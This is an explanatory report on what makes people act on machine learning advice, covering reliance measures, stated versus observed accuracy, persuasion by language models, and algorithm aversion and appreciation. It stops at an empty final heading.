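# What makes people act on a machine learning model: accuracy, output variance, performance reports and trust

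## What counts as acting on a model, and how is it measured?

A machine learning model is a computer program that derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Developers train it on thousands of past cases, such as loans or photographs of moles, along with their outcomes, and then use it to predict new ones. In medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, the prediction usually goes to a person as advice, for example that a mole is probably malignant or that an applicant will probably repay. That person makes the final decision and is responsible for it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside experts. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses.

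How much good a model does depends on what people do with its advice. Even an accurate model has no effect if everyone ignores it, and widespread reliance on a poor one does harm. Researchers who study this choice have borrowed ideas from older research on automation and on how people take advice from one another.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

People can understand a model without trusting it, and use its advice without doing either. Someone who understands a model can explain roughly how it gets from inputs to output, or can guess its output on a new case. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the model will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had people rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale.

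A person relies on a model when they use its output in their own decision, whatever they feel about the model. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank adviser whom a client distrusts but whose advice still looks like the best option available. A client can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. A later section covers experiments on how closely trust scores match behaviour.

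The literature does not consistently distinguish trust from reliance. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, used "trust" both for a survey answer and for how often people changed their prediction to match the model's. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, separated trust perceptions from trusting behaviour, which this report calls reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chatbot for industrial decisions, recorded "intended reliance", meaning how willing participants said they were to rely on the system in later tasks. This measure falls between the two, but is closer to an attitude than to an action.

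### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, and the first experiment by Yin and colleagues is a good example. They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read a profile of someone who had taken part in a real speed-dating event, including that person's ratings of their date, and predicted whether he or she would want to see the date again. The participant then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep or change the first answer. Everyone did this forty times, and halfway through, a screen showed them their own accuracy and the model's. The speed daters had recorded what they wanted, so the researchers could mark every prediction right or wrong.

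A person's first answer, given before they see the model's advice, is the main evidence of whether the advice changed anything. A final answer that matches the model's doesn't show this on its own, because the person may have thought so all along. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason to record the first answer, because a mistake caused by wrong advice differs from one the person would have made anyway.

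Asking for a first answer has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs people don't make a separate decision before seeing the advice, and that they may stick to an answer once they have given it. The alternative is to show one group the advice together with the case and compare their answers with those of a group that gets no advice. If people without advice match the model on 60% of cases and people with advice match it on 75%, the advice moved about 15% of answers towards the model, on balance, but the comparison does not show which ones.

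*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of reliance measures, found that 20 of 22 experiments asked participants for a first answer before giving them advice. Four showed advice straight away, some of them as part of a larger set of experiments. The review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance, which is easier to do when participants have given a first answer, so this design is probably less dominant in the field as a whole. Twenty of the 22 experiments used paid online workers or other laypeople, and seven used a simulated model instead of a real one.

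### Accuracy in testing and accuracy in use

Users often know how accurate a model was in testing before they start using it. To measure this accuracy, developers set some examples aside before training (the held-out data) and calculate the share that the trained model gets right. They keep these examples out of training because a model can do well on examples it was trained on without having learned anything that applies to new ones.

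Accuracy on held-out data can still mislead because the cases a user meets may come from a different hospital, country or year than the test data. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run can also easily score 70% or 90% on twenty cases by chance.

Experimenters sometimes deliberately choose cases on which a model's accuracy differs from its test accuracy. Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 held-out speed daters, then picked forty events on which all four made identical predictions. Participants read different accuracy figures but saw the same advice, which was right on 80% of the first twenty events. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in testing, but the researchers chose sixteen reviews so that it was right on exactly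 half, and they gave participants no accuracy figure. This selection provides plenty of wrong advice to study, but it also makes the classifier much less accurate for participants than its test score suggests.

### Counting reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of all tasks in which the person's final answer matches the model's. It includes tasks on which the person would have agreed anyway. The switch fraction excludes those tasks. It is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer.

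*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that people almost never change an answer that the model has just confirmed, so leaving out the initial agreements loses little information about switching, but it does shrink the data. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, with over 41,000 decisions on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes, people and models disagreed on about 33% of cases. At that rate, a forty-task session yields about thirteen useful observations per person. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants switched in between 34% and 50% of disagreements, depending on what the screen showed alongside or in place of the bare prediction, but too few cases remained for the statistical tests to detect a difference between the conditions.

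For numerical estimates, such as a house price, people can move part of the way, so researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees a prediction of 160 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 30/60, or 0.5. Zero means that they ignored the advice and 1 that they adopted it whole. The measure has no value when the advice equals the first guess. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction the other way up in their appendix, which would leave it undefined for anyone who ignored the advice.)

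None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a pair that does:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

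A perfect score is 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Low relative AI reliance means people reject correct advice (under-reliance), and low relative self-reliance means they accept wrong advice (over-reliance).

### A worked example

Suppose a person does 20 yes-or-no tasks with a model's help. Their initial answers match the model's on 12 tasks, and 11 of those shared answers are correct. On the other 8, the two answers differ, so exactly one is correct.

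| First answers | Tasks | Person switches | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model agree | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| They disagree, model is right | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| They disagree, person is right | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 15 |

The person's final answer matched the model's on 12 + 3 = 15 tasks, an agreement fraction of 0.75. The person switched on 3 of 8 disagreements, a switch fraction of 0.375. Relative AI reliance is 2/5, or 0.40, and relative self-reliance is 2/3, or 0.67. Final accuracy is 75%, compared with 70% if the person had never switched and 80% if they had always switched.

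This person could have been more accurate without following the model more often. If they had made all three switches where the model was right, their accuracy would have been 85%, which is better than always switching and requires far less reliance on the model. Three switches in the wrong places would have given 55%. The agreement and switch fractions are the same in all three cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how final accuracy depends on how often a person accepts a model's recommendations in yes-or-no decisions. If the model is right on 70% of cases and the person accepts 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Someone who accepts and rejects at random would average 58%, which is worse than the model alone, because most of the recommendations they reject are right. More accurate models leave less room for useful overrides. If a model is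 90% accurate, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations is bound to do worse than the model alone.

The example also shows how much the result depends on the denominator. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review count all correct advice that people ended up following, including advice they already agreed with. By that count, the person in the example followed correct advice 13 times out of 16, or 81%, rather than 40%. The over-reliance rate also changes, from one in three of the cases where the person was right and the model wrong to one in eight under the formula in the review's appendix, which divides by all disagreements. Readers can't compare percentages from two papers without checking what each paper divides by.

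A high score for relative self-reliance can be misleading, because someone who never switches to the model's advice scores a perfect 1. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the advice without explanations switched to it about 30% of the time when it was right (their relative AI reliance) and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they barely distinguished right advice from wrong. The researchers nevertheless took the corresponding 72% for relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People in Berger and colleagues' larger collection seem to have done somewhat better, adopting right advice against their first answer in 34% of cases and giving up a right answer for wrong advice in about 20%.

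Splitting the results like this can also change how we interpret an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The gain came from cases where the advice was right, so it isn't evidence that people got better at spotting errors.

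### What an ideal decision-maker would do

All of these scores depend on how a decision turned out. Suppose a model is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of case, and a person with no better information follows it on the tenth, when it is wrong. That counts as over-reliance, although the person could not have chosen better at the time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge the choice by what the person could have known. They define reliance as the probability that the person takes the model's answer when it differs from their own first answer. This is the switch fraction written as a probability. They compare it with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and follows whichever source is more likely to be right on that case, or whichever has the higher expected payoff if some mistakes are worse than others.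 The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which this ideal decision-maker would side with the model. Following the model more often than that is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance.

Suppose the tasks in the example are photographs. Five of the eight disagreements concern clear photographs, and the model is right on four of them. The other three concern blurred photographs, and the model is right on one. The ideal decision-maker follows the model on the clear photographs and the person's first answer on the blurred ones, which gets 17 of the 20 tasks right, or 85%. Being right on every disagreement would give the hindsight score of 95%, but the decision-maker can't achieve that because nothing in the photographs shows which clear one the model will get wrong.

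The person in the example scored 75%, ten points below the ideal. Guo and colleagues divide that gap into two parts. An ideal decision-maker who could switch only three times, as the person did, would switch only on clear photographs and expect to score 79%. The person therefore lost six points by switching too rarely, which they call reliance loss, and four by switching on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by what the ideal decision-maker gains over the better of always following the model and never following it, which here is five points (85% minus 80%).

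The division matters because the remedies differ. Telling people how accurate a model is may help those who follow it too rarely, but people who follow it on the wrong cases need help telling the cases apart. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the model too much. Participants did follow the model more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused very little of the loss in performance, and nearly all of it came from following the model on the wrong questions.

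A second reanalysis used data from a 2021 study by Riccardo Fogliato and others, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who gave their own prediction before seeing the model's came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than those who saw the model's prediction from the start, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Asking for a first answer, as the standard experiment does, can therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

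These results depend on estimating what the ideal decision-maker could know, which is hard when almost every case is unique. The main figures use an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the right answer to each unique case, so they overstate what a real person could achieve. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions.

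The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, and most of the other measures need a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has none. For example, someone who asked a language model to draft a letter and then rewrote half of it did not start with an answer to switch from, and the draft may be neither right nor wrong.

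## Do people follow a model more when it is said to be accurate, or seen to be?

People follow a model more both when they read that it did well in testing and when they learn that it did well on the cases they worked on with it. Once they know how it did on those cases, the test figure influences them less, though usually still somewhat. The main evidence is three speed-dating experiments that Yin and colleagues published in 2019. Later work with language models suggests that a model's record changes people's behaviour only if somebody tells them which answers were right.

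### The test figure before and after feedback

In the first experiment, which the previous section described, all 1,994 people saw the same advice, so differences between the groups came from the test accuracy they had read (60%, 70%, 90%, 95% or none). This figure appeared in the instructions and beside every prediction. The feedback after twenty dates gave only total scores (always 80% for the model), so participants never found out which predictions were right.

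Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Switching rates differed little within each of these two clusters, so giving no figure had much the same effect as giving a mediocre one. After the feedback, the stated accuracy still affected switching, but only larger differences in it had a detectable effect. The 60% group still switched detectably less often than the 90% and 95% groups, but the 70% group no longer did.

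Yin and colleagues measured the size of the effect with eta squared, the share of all the variation in an outcome that goes with the group people were in. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the overall average, square it, and add up the squares. That is the total variation. Then do the same with each person's group average in place of their own score, and divide:

eta squared = variation between group averages / total variation

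The result is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if the group alone determines the score. For the switch fraction, it was 0.061 before the feedback and 0.014 after, so the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the differences between people at first and 1.4% later. The agreement fraction and participants' ratings of their trust showed the same pattern.

The fall looks steeper than it is because eta squared uses squared distances. If the whole effect lay between people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and everyone else, the gap between the two groups' averages would have shrunk from about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of one person from the average) to about a quarter. If people's switch fractions had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the gap would have gone from about 15 points to 7. So one screen of feedback roughly halved the effect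 of the stated accuracy.

Paying participants for correct answers made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model or to how its stated accuracy affected them. Everyone earned $1.50, and some participants, chosen at random, also earned ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. Four dollars is a lot for this task, but as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, the result is weak evidence about decisions with stakes as high as a doctor's.

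The lower accuracy figures probably led people to give fewer correct answers. They were true of the models' tests but a poor guide to these forty dates, on which the advice was right 80% of the time. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants matched or beat that score in the first half. Nearly everyone else could have scored higher by following the model more, and those who had read 60% or 70% followed it less than those who had read 90% or 95%.

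### A poor record and a perfect one

The 80% record was an arbitrary choice, so the second experiment tried two others. Its 757 participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate in testing. The model's advice was right on 55% of the dates for some participants and on every date for the rest. Before the feedback, people followed the "90%" model more than the "60%" model, as in the first experiment. Those who learned that the model had a perfect record still did so afterward. Among those who learned that it had been right 55% of the time, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.515, meaning that if the stated accuracy had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time).

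This design could not compare the two records directly, because people who saw the 55% record judged different dates from those who saw the 100% record. In the third experiment, 1,042 people read a test figure of 50% or 90%, and the advice they received in the first half was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of the dates. In the second half, everyone judged the same dates with the same advice, which was right 80% of the time, so the effects of the records could be compared. A better record in the first half led to more switching in the second, whichever test figure people had read.

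The test figure still affected people's behaviour in the third experiment, even among those who had seen the 55% record, which seems to contradict the second experiment. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the figures they compared, which were 50% and 90% in the third experiment but only 60% and 90% in the second. A wider gap in the figures should produce a larger difference in behaviour, which is easier to detect with about the same number of people per group (roughly 175 to 190).

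That explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in two other ways. In a yes-or-no task, 50% is no better than a coin toss, so people may have read it as "useless" rather than as slightly worse than 60%. Also, the accuracy of the advice in the second half stayed at 55% in the second experiment but rose to 80% in the third, and people who saw more bad advice may have rejected it on sight, regardless of the figure. Moreover, one significant result and one non-significant result don't show that the true effects differ. The cautious reading is that a bad record weakens the effect of the test figure, but nobody has shown that it eliminates the effect.

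### What people compare the record with

Yin and colleagues also went back to their first two experiments to ask how people decide whether the feedback is good news. They considered three possibilities:

- Stated against observed: people rely on the model more if its record beats its test figure, and less if it falls short.
- Self against stated: people rely on it more if its test figure beats their own score.
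- Self against observed: people rely on it more if its record beats their own score on the same cases.

The first possibility does not fit the people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate. The 80% accuracy they then saw was lower than they had been told, yet their final answers matched the model's more often after the feedback than before.

To test the second, the researchers picked out 176 people who scored higher than the figure they had read but lower than the model's 80%, such as someone who had read 60% and scored 70%. If these people were comparing themselves with the figure they had read, they should have relied on the model less in the second half. Instead, their switch fractions rose by 11 to 23 percentage points in the four groups concerned, although the rise was statistically significant only in the two larger groups.

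The remaining explanation, that people compare their own score with the model's record, fits most of the data. The exception comes from the second experiment, where some people were told the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 55% right and scored even lower themselves. If the explanation held for them, they would have relied on the model more, since it had still outperformed them. Instead, their switch fraction fell by about one percentage point, which is no detectable change. People apparently give a model little credit for outperforming them when its accuracy is far below the stated figure.

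This analysis is weaker than the experiments themselves because the researchers did not plan it in advance and everyone got feedback. Without a group that worked through all forty dates with no feedback, the analysis cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, boredom or tiredness. Also, hardly anyone in the first experiment outscored the model, and those are the people who should have relied on it less. The result still supports Yin and colleagues' easy-to-follow advice that people try the task alone first, so that they know how good they are before they decide how much help they need.

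### How much can twenty cases show?

Participants gave a lot of weight to a record of twenty cases, but sixteen right out of twenty is compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94% (the 95% confidence interval). That interval assumes the cases were a random sample, which they were not in these experiments.

The table shows the interval for each record in the speed-dating experiments, and the chances that a 60% accurate model and a 90% accurate model would each produce exactly that record.

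| Right out of 20 | 95% interval | Chance for a 60% model | Chance for a 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (55%) | 32% to 77% | 16% | 0.005% |
| 16 (80%) | 56% to 94% | 3.5% | 9% |
| 20 (100%) | 83% to 100% | 0.004% | 12% |

Getting 16 predictions right out of 20 is only weak evidence that a model is 90% accurate rather than 60%, because a 90% model would produce that record only about two and a half times as often. It would take about 250 cases to narrow the estimate to between 75% and 85%.

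A test on held-out data usually covers many more than twenty cases, and in this study it covered 500 speed daters. If the twenty new cases are of the same kind, it makes sense to pool them with the 500. A model that got 300 right in testing and 16 right in use has 316 out of 520, or 61%. One that got 450 right in testing has 466 out of 520, or 90%. The feedback should therefore have narrowed the gap between these two models only from 30 points to about 29 and hardly affected how differently people treated them, but it halved that difference.

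People overreacted by that standard, but it holds only if the test applies to the cases at hand. Participants knew only that the developers had used "a large data set". A doctor whose patients differ from those in the test has good reason to give more weight to the model's record on their own patients, however short.

The extreme records are hard to explain by chance. A 90% model would get eleven or fewer right out of twenty about once in 17,000 attempts, so anyone who sees that record should conclude that the test figure doesn't hold for these cases, as participants in the second experiment seem to have done. A 60% model would get all twenty right only about once in 27,000 attempts, but the low figure still put people off after they saw that record. Perhaps people give up a good test figure more readily than a bad one, although the third experiment counts against this, since the figure kept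 some influence after a 55% record.

Comparing oneself with the model over twenty cases is just as unreliable. Suppose a person and a model disagree on seven of the twenty, and the model is right on five of those. The model might then score sixteen and the person thirteen, but two equally good judges would split seven disagreements at least that unevenly 45% of the time. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend that designers show how uncertain a short record is, so that users don't give up on a good model after an unlucky start.

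### Does the figure itself matter?

In the speed-dating experiments, people responded to how high the model's stated accuracy was. Another experiment from the same year suggests that stating any accuracy figure can raise reliance. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The model was a simple word-counting classifier that was 87% accurate on held-out reviews.

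People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 61.9%, and it rose to 74.6% when the screen also showed that the model had "an accuracy of approximately 87%". The accuracy statement therefore added 12.7 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the model's answer alone. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the model's, so the study measured how often they agreed with the model, not how often they changed their minds to match it.

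Lai and Tan then told other groups, falsely, that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Agreement with the model dropped only slightly as the stated accuracy fell, and even people who read "50%" agreed with it more than people who read no figure. When people also read that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell by about 10% and was no longer distinguishable from agreement among those who read no figure. Many participants had probably taken the percentage as a general sign of quality without working out what it implied. A later section covers other ways to explain accuracy, such as analogies.

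In the speed-dating study, by contrast, people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate did not follow it noticeably more than people given no figure. Task difficulty may explain the difference. Most people have some idea of who will want a second date, and roughly a third of the participants who read "60%" beat that score themselves in the first half. People judging hotel reviews were guessing, so they would lose nothing by following even a model that was right half the time, and may have needed little encouragement to do so.

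A follow-up a year later, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), found no clear benefit from the accuracy statement. It used the same reviews and a nearly identical classifier, which scored 86% in testing. All 480 participants went through a tutorial on how fake reviews differ from genuine ones, then judged twenty reviews with one of six levels of help. Three of the six groups saw the model's answer and coloured highlights on the words that had influenced it. One of these groups had no further help, another could also look up written guidelines, and the third had the guidelines and was told that the model was approximately 86% accurate. The three groups followed the model about equally often, and no two differed significantly.

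One possible reason the statement mattered in 2019 and not in 2020 is that the first study added it to a bare answer, while the second added it to an answer that already came with highlights and guidelines. In the 2019 study, people reached 72.5% with highlights and no accuracy figure, almost as high as the 74.6% they reached with the figure. The figure may therefore have added little once people had the highlights.

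The tutorial probably contributed too. Participants judged ten example reviews, and after each one they saw the correct answer and the model's prediction, which was right every time. Lai and colleagues had taken these examples from the training data, on which the model did better than on new reviews. Participants had therefore seen a perfect record before they read "86%", and the speed-dating experiments suggest that seeing a model's record reduces the effect of its stated accuracy.

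The 2020 study may also have been too small. In the first speed-dating experiment, the gap left after feedback was about a quarter of a standard deviation. A comparison between two groups of 80 people would detect a gap of that size only about one time in three. The 2020 result therefore rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. Lai and colleagues warn that their study can be compared only loosely with the earlier one, because they did not assign people at random between the two. A direct test would take one pool of participants and vary the statement, the highlights and the tutorial separately.

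Users may also see a separate confidence score for each prediction, a combination that Rechkemmer and Yin tested and that a later section covers.

### Language models and the need for feedback

Few studies have tested how people respond to a stated accuracy figure for a language model. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found no earlier study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied stated or observed accuracy. Their own experiments varied the model's track record but gave no accuracy figure, so we still largely have to guess the effect of telling someone that a chatbot is "90% accurate" from older work on classifiers.

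Their evidence on the record itself is good. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered thirty hard two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for in each conversation. In the first four, this was the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant's first answer, so the share of people it persuaded is the switch fraction for that question.

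The model persuaded 95% of participants for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. When Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with 128 students and no feedback, the shares were 90%, 88% and, for those who had been given four wrong answers in a row, 89%.

Participants in those two experiments had felt very unsure about the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. To make persuasion harder, the third experiment used as its fifth question the one that each participant had been most confident about and had answered correctly. The 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. Some had conversations with the model, which argued for the wrong answer, and others just saw a line giving that answer with no argument. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer.

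| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people got feedback, the model's record made a large difference to how much they followed it, both in conversation and when they saw only its answer. Without feedback, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People followed the model more in conversation, which shows how much a fluent argument adds, but Jones and colleagues found no clear sign that conversation made people better or worse at learning from the record.

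Given these results, it matters that "observed accuracy" in the speed-dating experiments was a percentage the researchers calculated and showed to participants, who did not have to notice any errors themselves. Most people who consult a language model see no such figure. They often ask because they don't know the answer, and the outcome of a financial or medical decision may come months later or never show whether the advice was good.

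People can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite experiments from 2000 by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and learned to discount poor human advisers without seeing the right answers. A date that is wrong by three centuries is easy to notice, but a wrong choice between two options is hard to tell from a right one, particularly when a persuasive argument supports it.

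The experiments used an extreme case, because the models people normally use are not instructed to mislead and are not wrong every time. OpenAI has also since withdrawn GPT-4.5. But a more accurate model would be harder to judge from experience. One that is right 95% of the time has an 81% chance of making no mistakes in four questions and a 36% chance of making none in twenty. Even if someone checked every answer, many users would see the same perfect record as they would with a flawless model.

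## What happens after people see a model make a mistake?

People who have watched a statistical model make forecasts, and so have seen it make mistakes, are less willing to bet on it than people who have not, even when the model beats the human alternative. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Yet people who have seen no errors often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to identical advice from other people, which is called algorithm appreciation. Most of the evidence on both comes from studies of simple statistical formulas and predates the wide use of language models.

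### Betting on a model after watching it miss

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 people in all. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read details from real students' applications, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's eventual success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

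The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups for a practice stage:

- The control group skipped this stage and saw no forecasts.
- The human group made fifteen forecasts and saw the student's true percentile after each.
- The model group saw fifteen of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile.
- The model-and-human group made fifteen forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true percentile each time.

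Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile earned a dollar.

Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human group and varied the bonus rule. Studies 3a and 3b ran on Mechanical Turk, where people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice forecasts, they were paid for one more, earning a dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 was again about the business students, but people chose between the model and an earlier participant.

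In all four studies that compared groups, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. The size of the gap follows from the published chi-squared tests, which check whether two groups choose differently:

gap = √(χ² / N) × √(p(1 − p)) / √(w(1 − w))

Here χ² is the test result, N is the number of people compared, w is the share of them who had watched the model and p is the share who chose it. Any value of p between 30% and 70% gives the same gap to within four percentage points.

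The table compares the model-and-human group with everyone who had not seen the model perform. Its last column leaves out people who did better than the model in practice.

| Study | Human alternative | Average error in practice (model, human) | Fall in share betting on the model | Fall among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | Oneself | 23 and 27 percentiles | about 40 points | about 32 points |
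| 3a (states) | Oneself | 4.3 and 8.5 ranks | about 13 points | about 10 points (not significant) |
| 3b (states) | Oneself | 4.4 and 8.3 ranks | about 15 points | about 12 points |
| 4 (students) | Another participant | 23 and 27 percentiles | about 23 points | about 16 points |

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model's were more accurate than the human's for 610 of them (83%). Seeing a human make errors had no comparable effect. People who had seen their own errors, or another participant's, were not significantly less likely to bet on the human, even though those errors were larger than the model's.

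The business-school model was a poor forecaster, though. It would have earned $1.78 of the possible $10, so about 18% of its forecasts were within five percentiles of the correct answer, compared with 14% of people's own. If the students were spread evenly, guessing the 50th percentile every time would have been off by about 25 percentiles on average. The model's average error was 23, only slightly better, and people did worse. Participants had therefore seen the model miss by more than five percentiles about four times in five, and betting on themselves cost them an average of 40 cents.

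In the airline task, where the model's errors were half the size of people's, the fall was much smaller. People may respond partly to how good the model looks, but the airline studies also used different participants, who bet on one forecast instead of ten. Dietvorst and colleagues assume that people would choose the model if its advantage were large enough, but say that algorithms seldom beat people by more than they did in these studies.

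### Why errors cost the model more than the human

In Study 1, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 among those who had. The two groups hardly differed in their confidence in their own forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in themselves, but most of them bet on their own forecasts. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they would rely on it.

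Mistaken beliefs about accuracy do not explain this well. People in the model-and-human group estimated that 37% of the model's forecasts and 32% of their own would land within five percentiles of the actual result. Both estimates were more than double the true rates, but the difference between them was about right.

In Study 3b, people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. This counts against an older explanation, that people want perfect forecasts and think only a human can make them. Even among the individuals who thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast, those who had seen it perform bet on it less often (55%) than those who had not (63%).

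Expectations probably still played a part. The control group in Study 3b thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. People who had watched it still expected about 15. Some of the lost confidence was therefore a justified correction. Confidence in the model could also drop further than confidence in the human, because the control group expected the human to get only 17 right.

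People also rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief gives people a reason to excuse human errors, since the next forecast may be better. But it was wrong in Study 2, where fifteen rounds of feedback hardly helped. People were off by 29.1 percentiles on average during practice and by 28.6 afterwards.

### When people prefer the algorithm

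In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people the same advice under different labels. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged those guesses.

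The weight of advice averaged 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for advice from the other participants. The preference also appeared in tasks that seem to depend more on taste. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when 286 people predicted how much someone would like a potential date. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, mostly from their own field, to predict the dating result, and on average these researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

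People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some participants read that the algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. They gave its estimate a weight of only 0.34, though they should have adopted it almost entirely, because an average of that many guesses is nearly always better than one person's. Participants who received one other person's estimate gave it a weight of 0.24, when weighting the two guesses equally would have been best.

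Seventy national security professionals did not show this preference. They gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of online participants who had received the same algorithmic advice. A later section covers professionals at work.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how well the algorithm had done, whereas participants in the 2015 studies became less willing to use the model after watching it perform. Most of the appreciation experiments compared an algorithm's advice with other people's advice, while most of the aversion studies compared it with the participant's own judgement. People generally give too little weight to anyone's advice, so those who refuse to follow an algorithm may be overconfident in their own judgement rather than averse to algorithms in particular.

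To separate these explanations, Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task from the 2015 studies with 403 new participants and showed them no past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was themselves. Attachment to their own judgement therefore weakened participants' preference for the algorithm but did not reverse it.

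The control groups in the 2015 studies behaved similarly. Logg and colleagues point out that people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with the view that people tend to start out in favour of an algorithm, and that many lose that preference when they see it make a mistake.

Some differences between studies remain unexplained. With the same airline materials, the 2015 control group showed no preference, while participants in 2019 preferred the algorithm two to one. Logg and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer system's advice after seeing it err.

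The speed-dating experiments of Yin and colleagues are harder to reconcile with these results, because most people followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong on 20% of dates. But they saw only total scores, and the model's was nearly always better than their own. Participants in the 2015 studies saw each miss separately and would have had to work out for themselves whether they or the model had done better. Perhaps errors put people off a model less when they are part of a favourable score than when they are seen one at a time, but these studies differed in too many other ways to establish that.

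### Letting people adjust the forecasts

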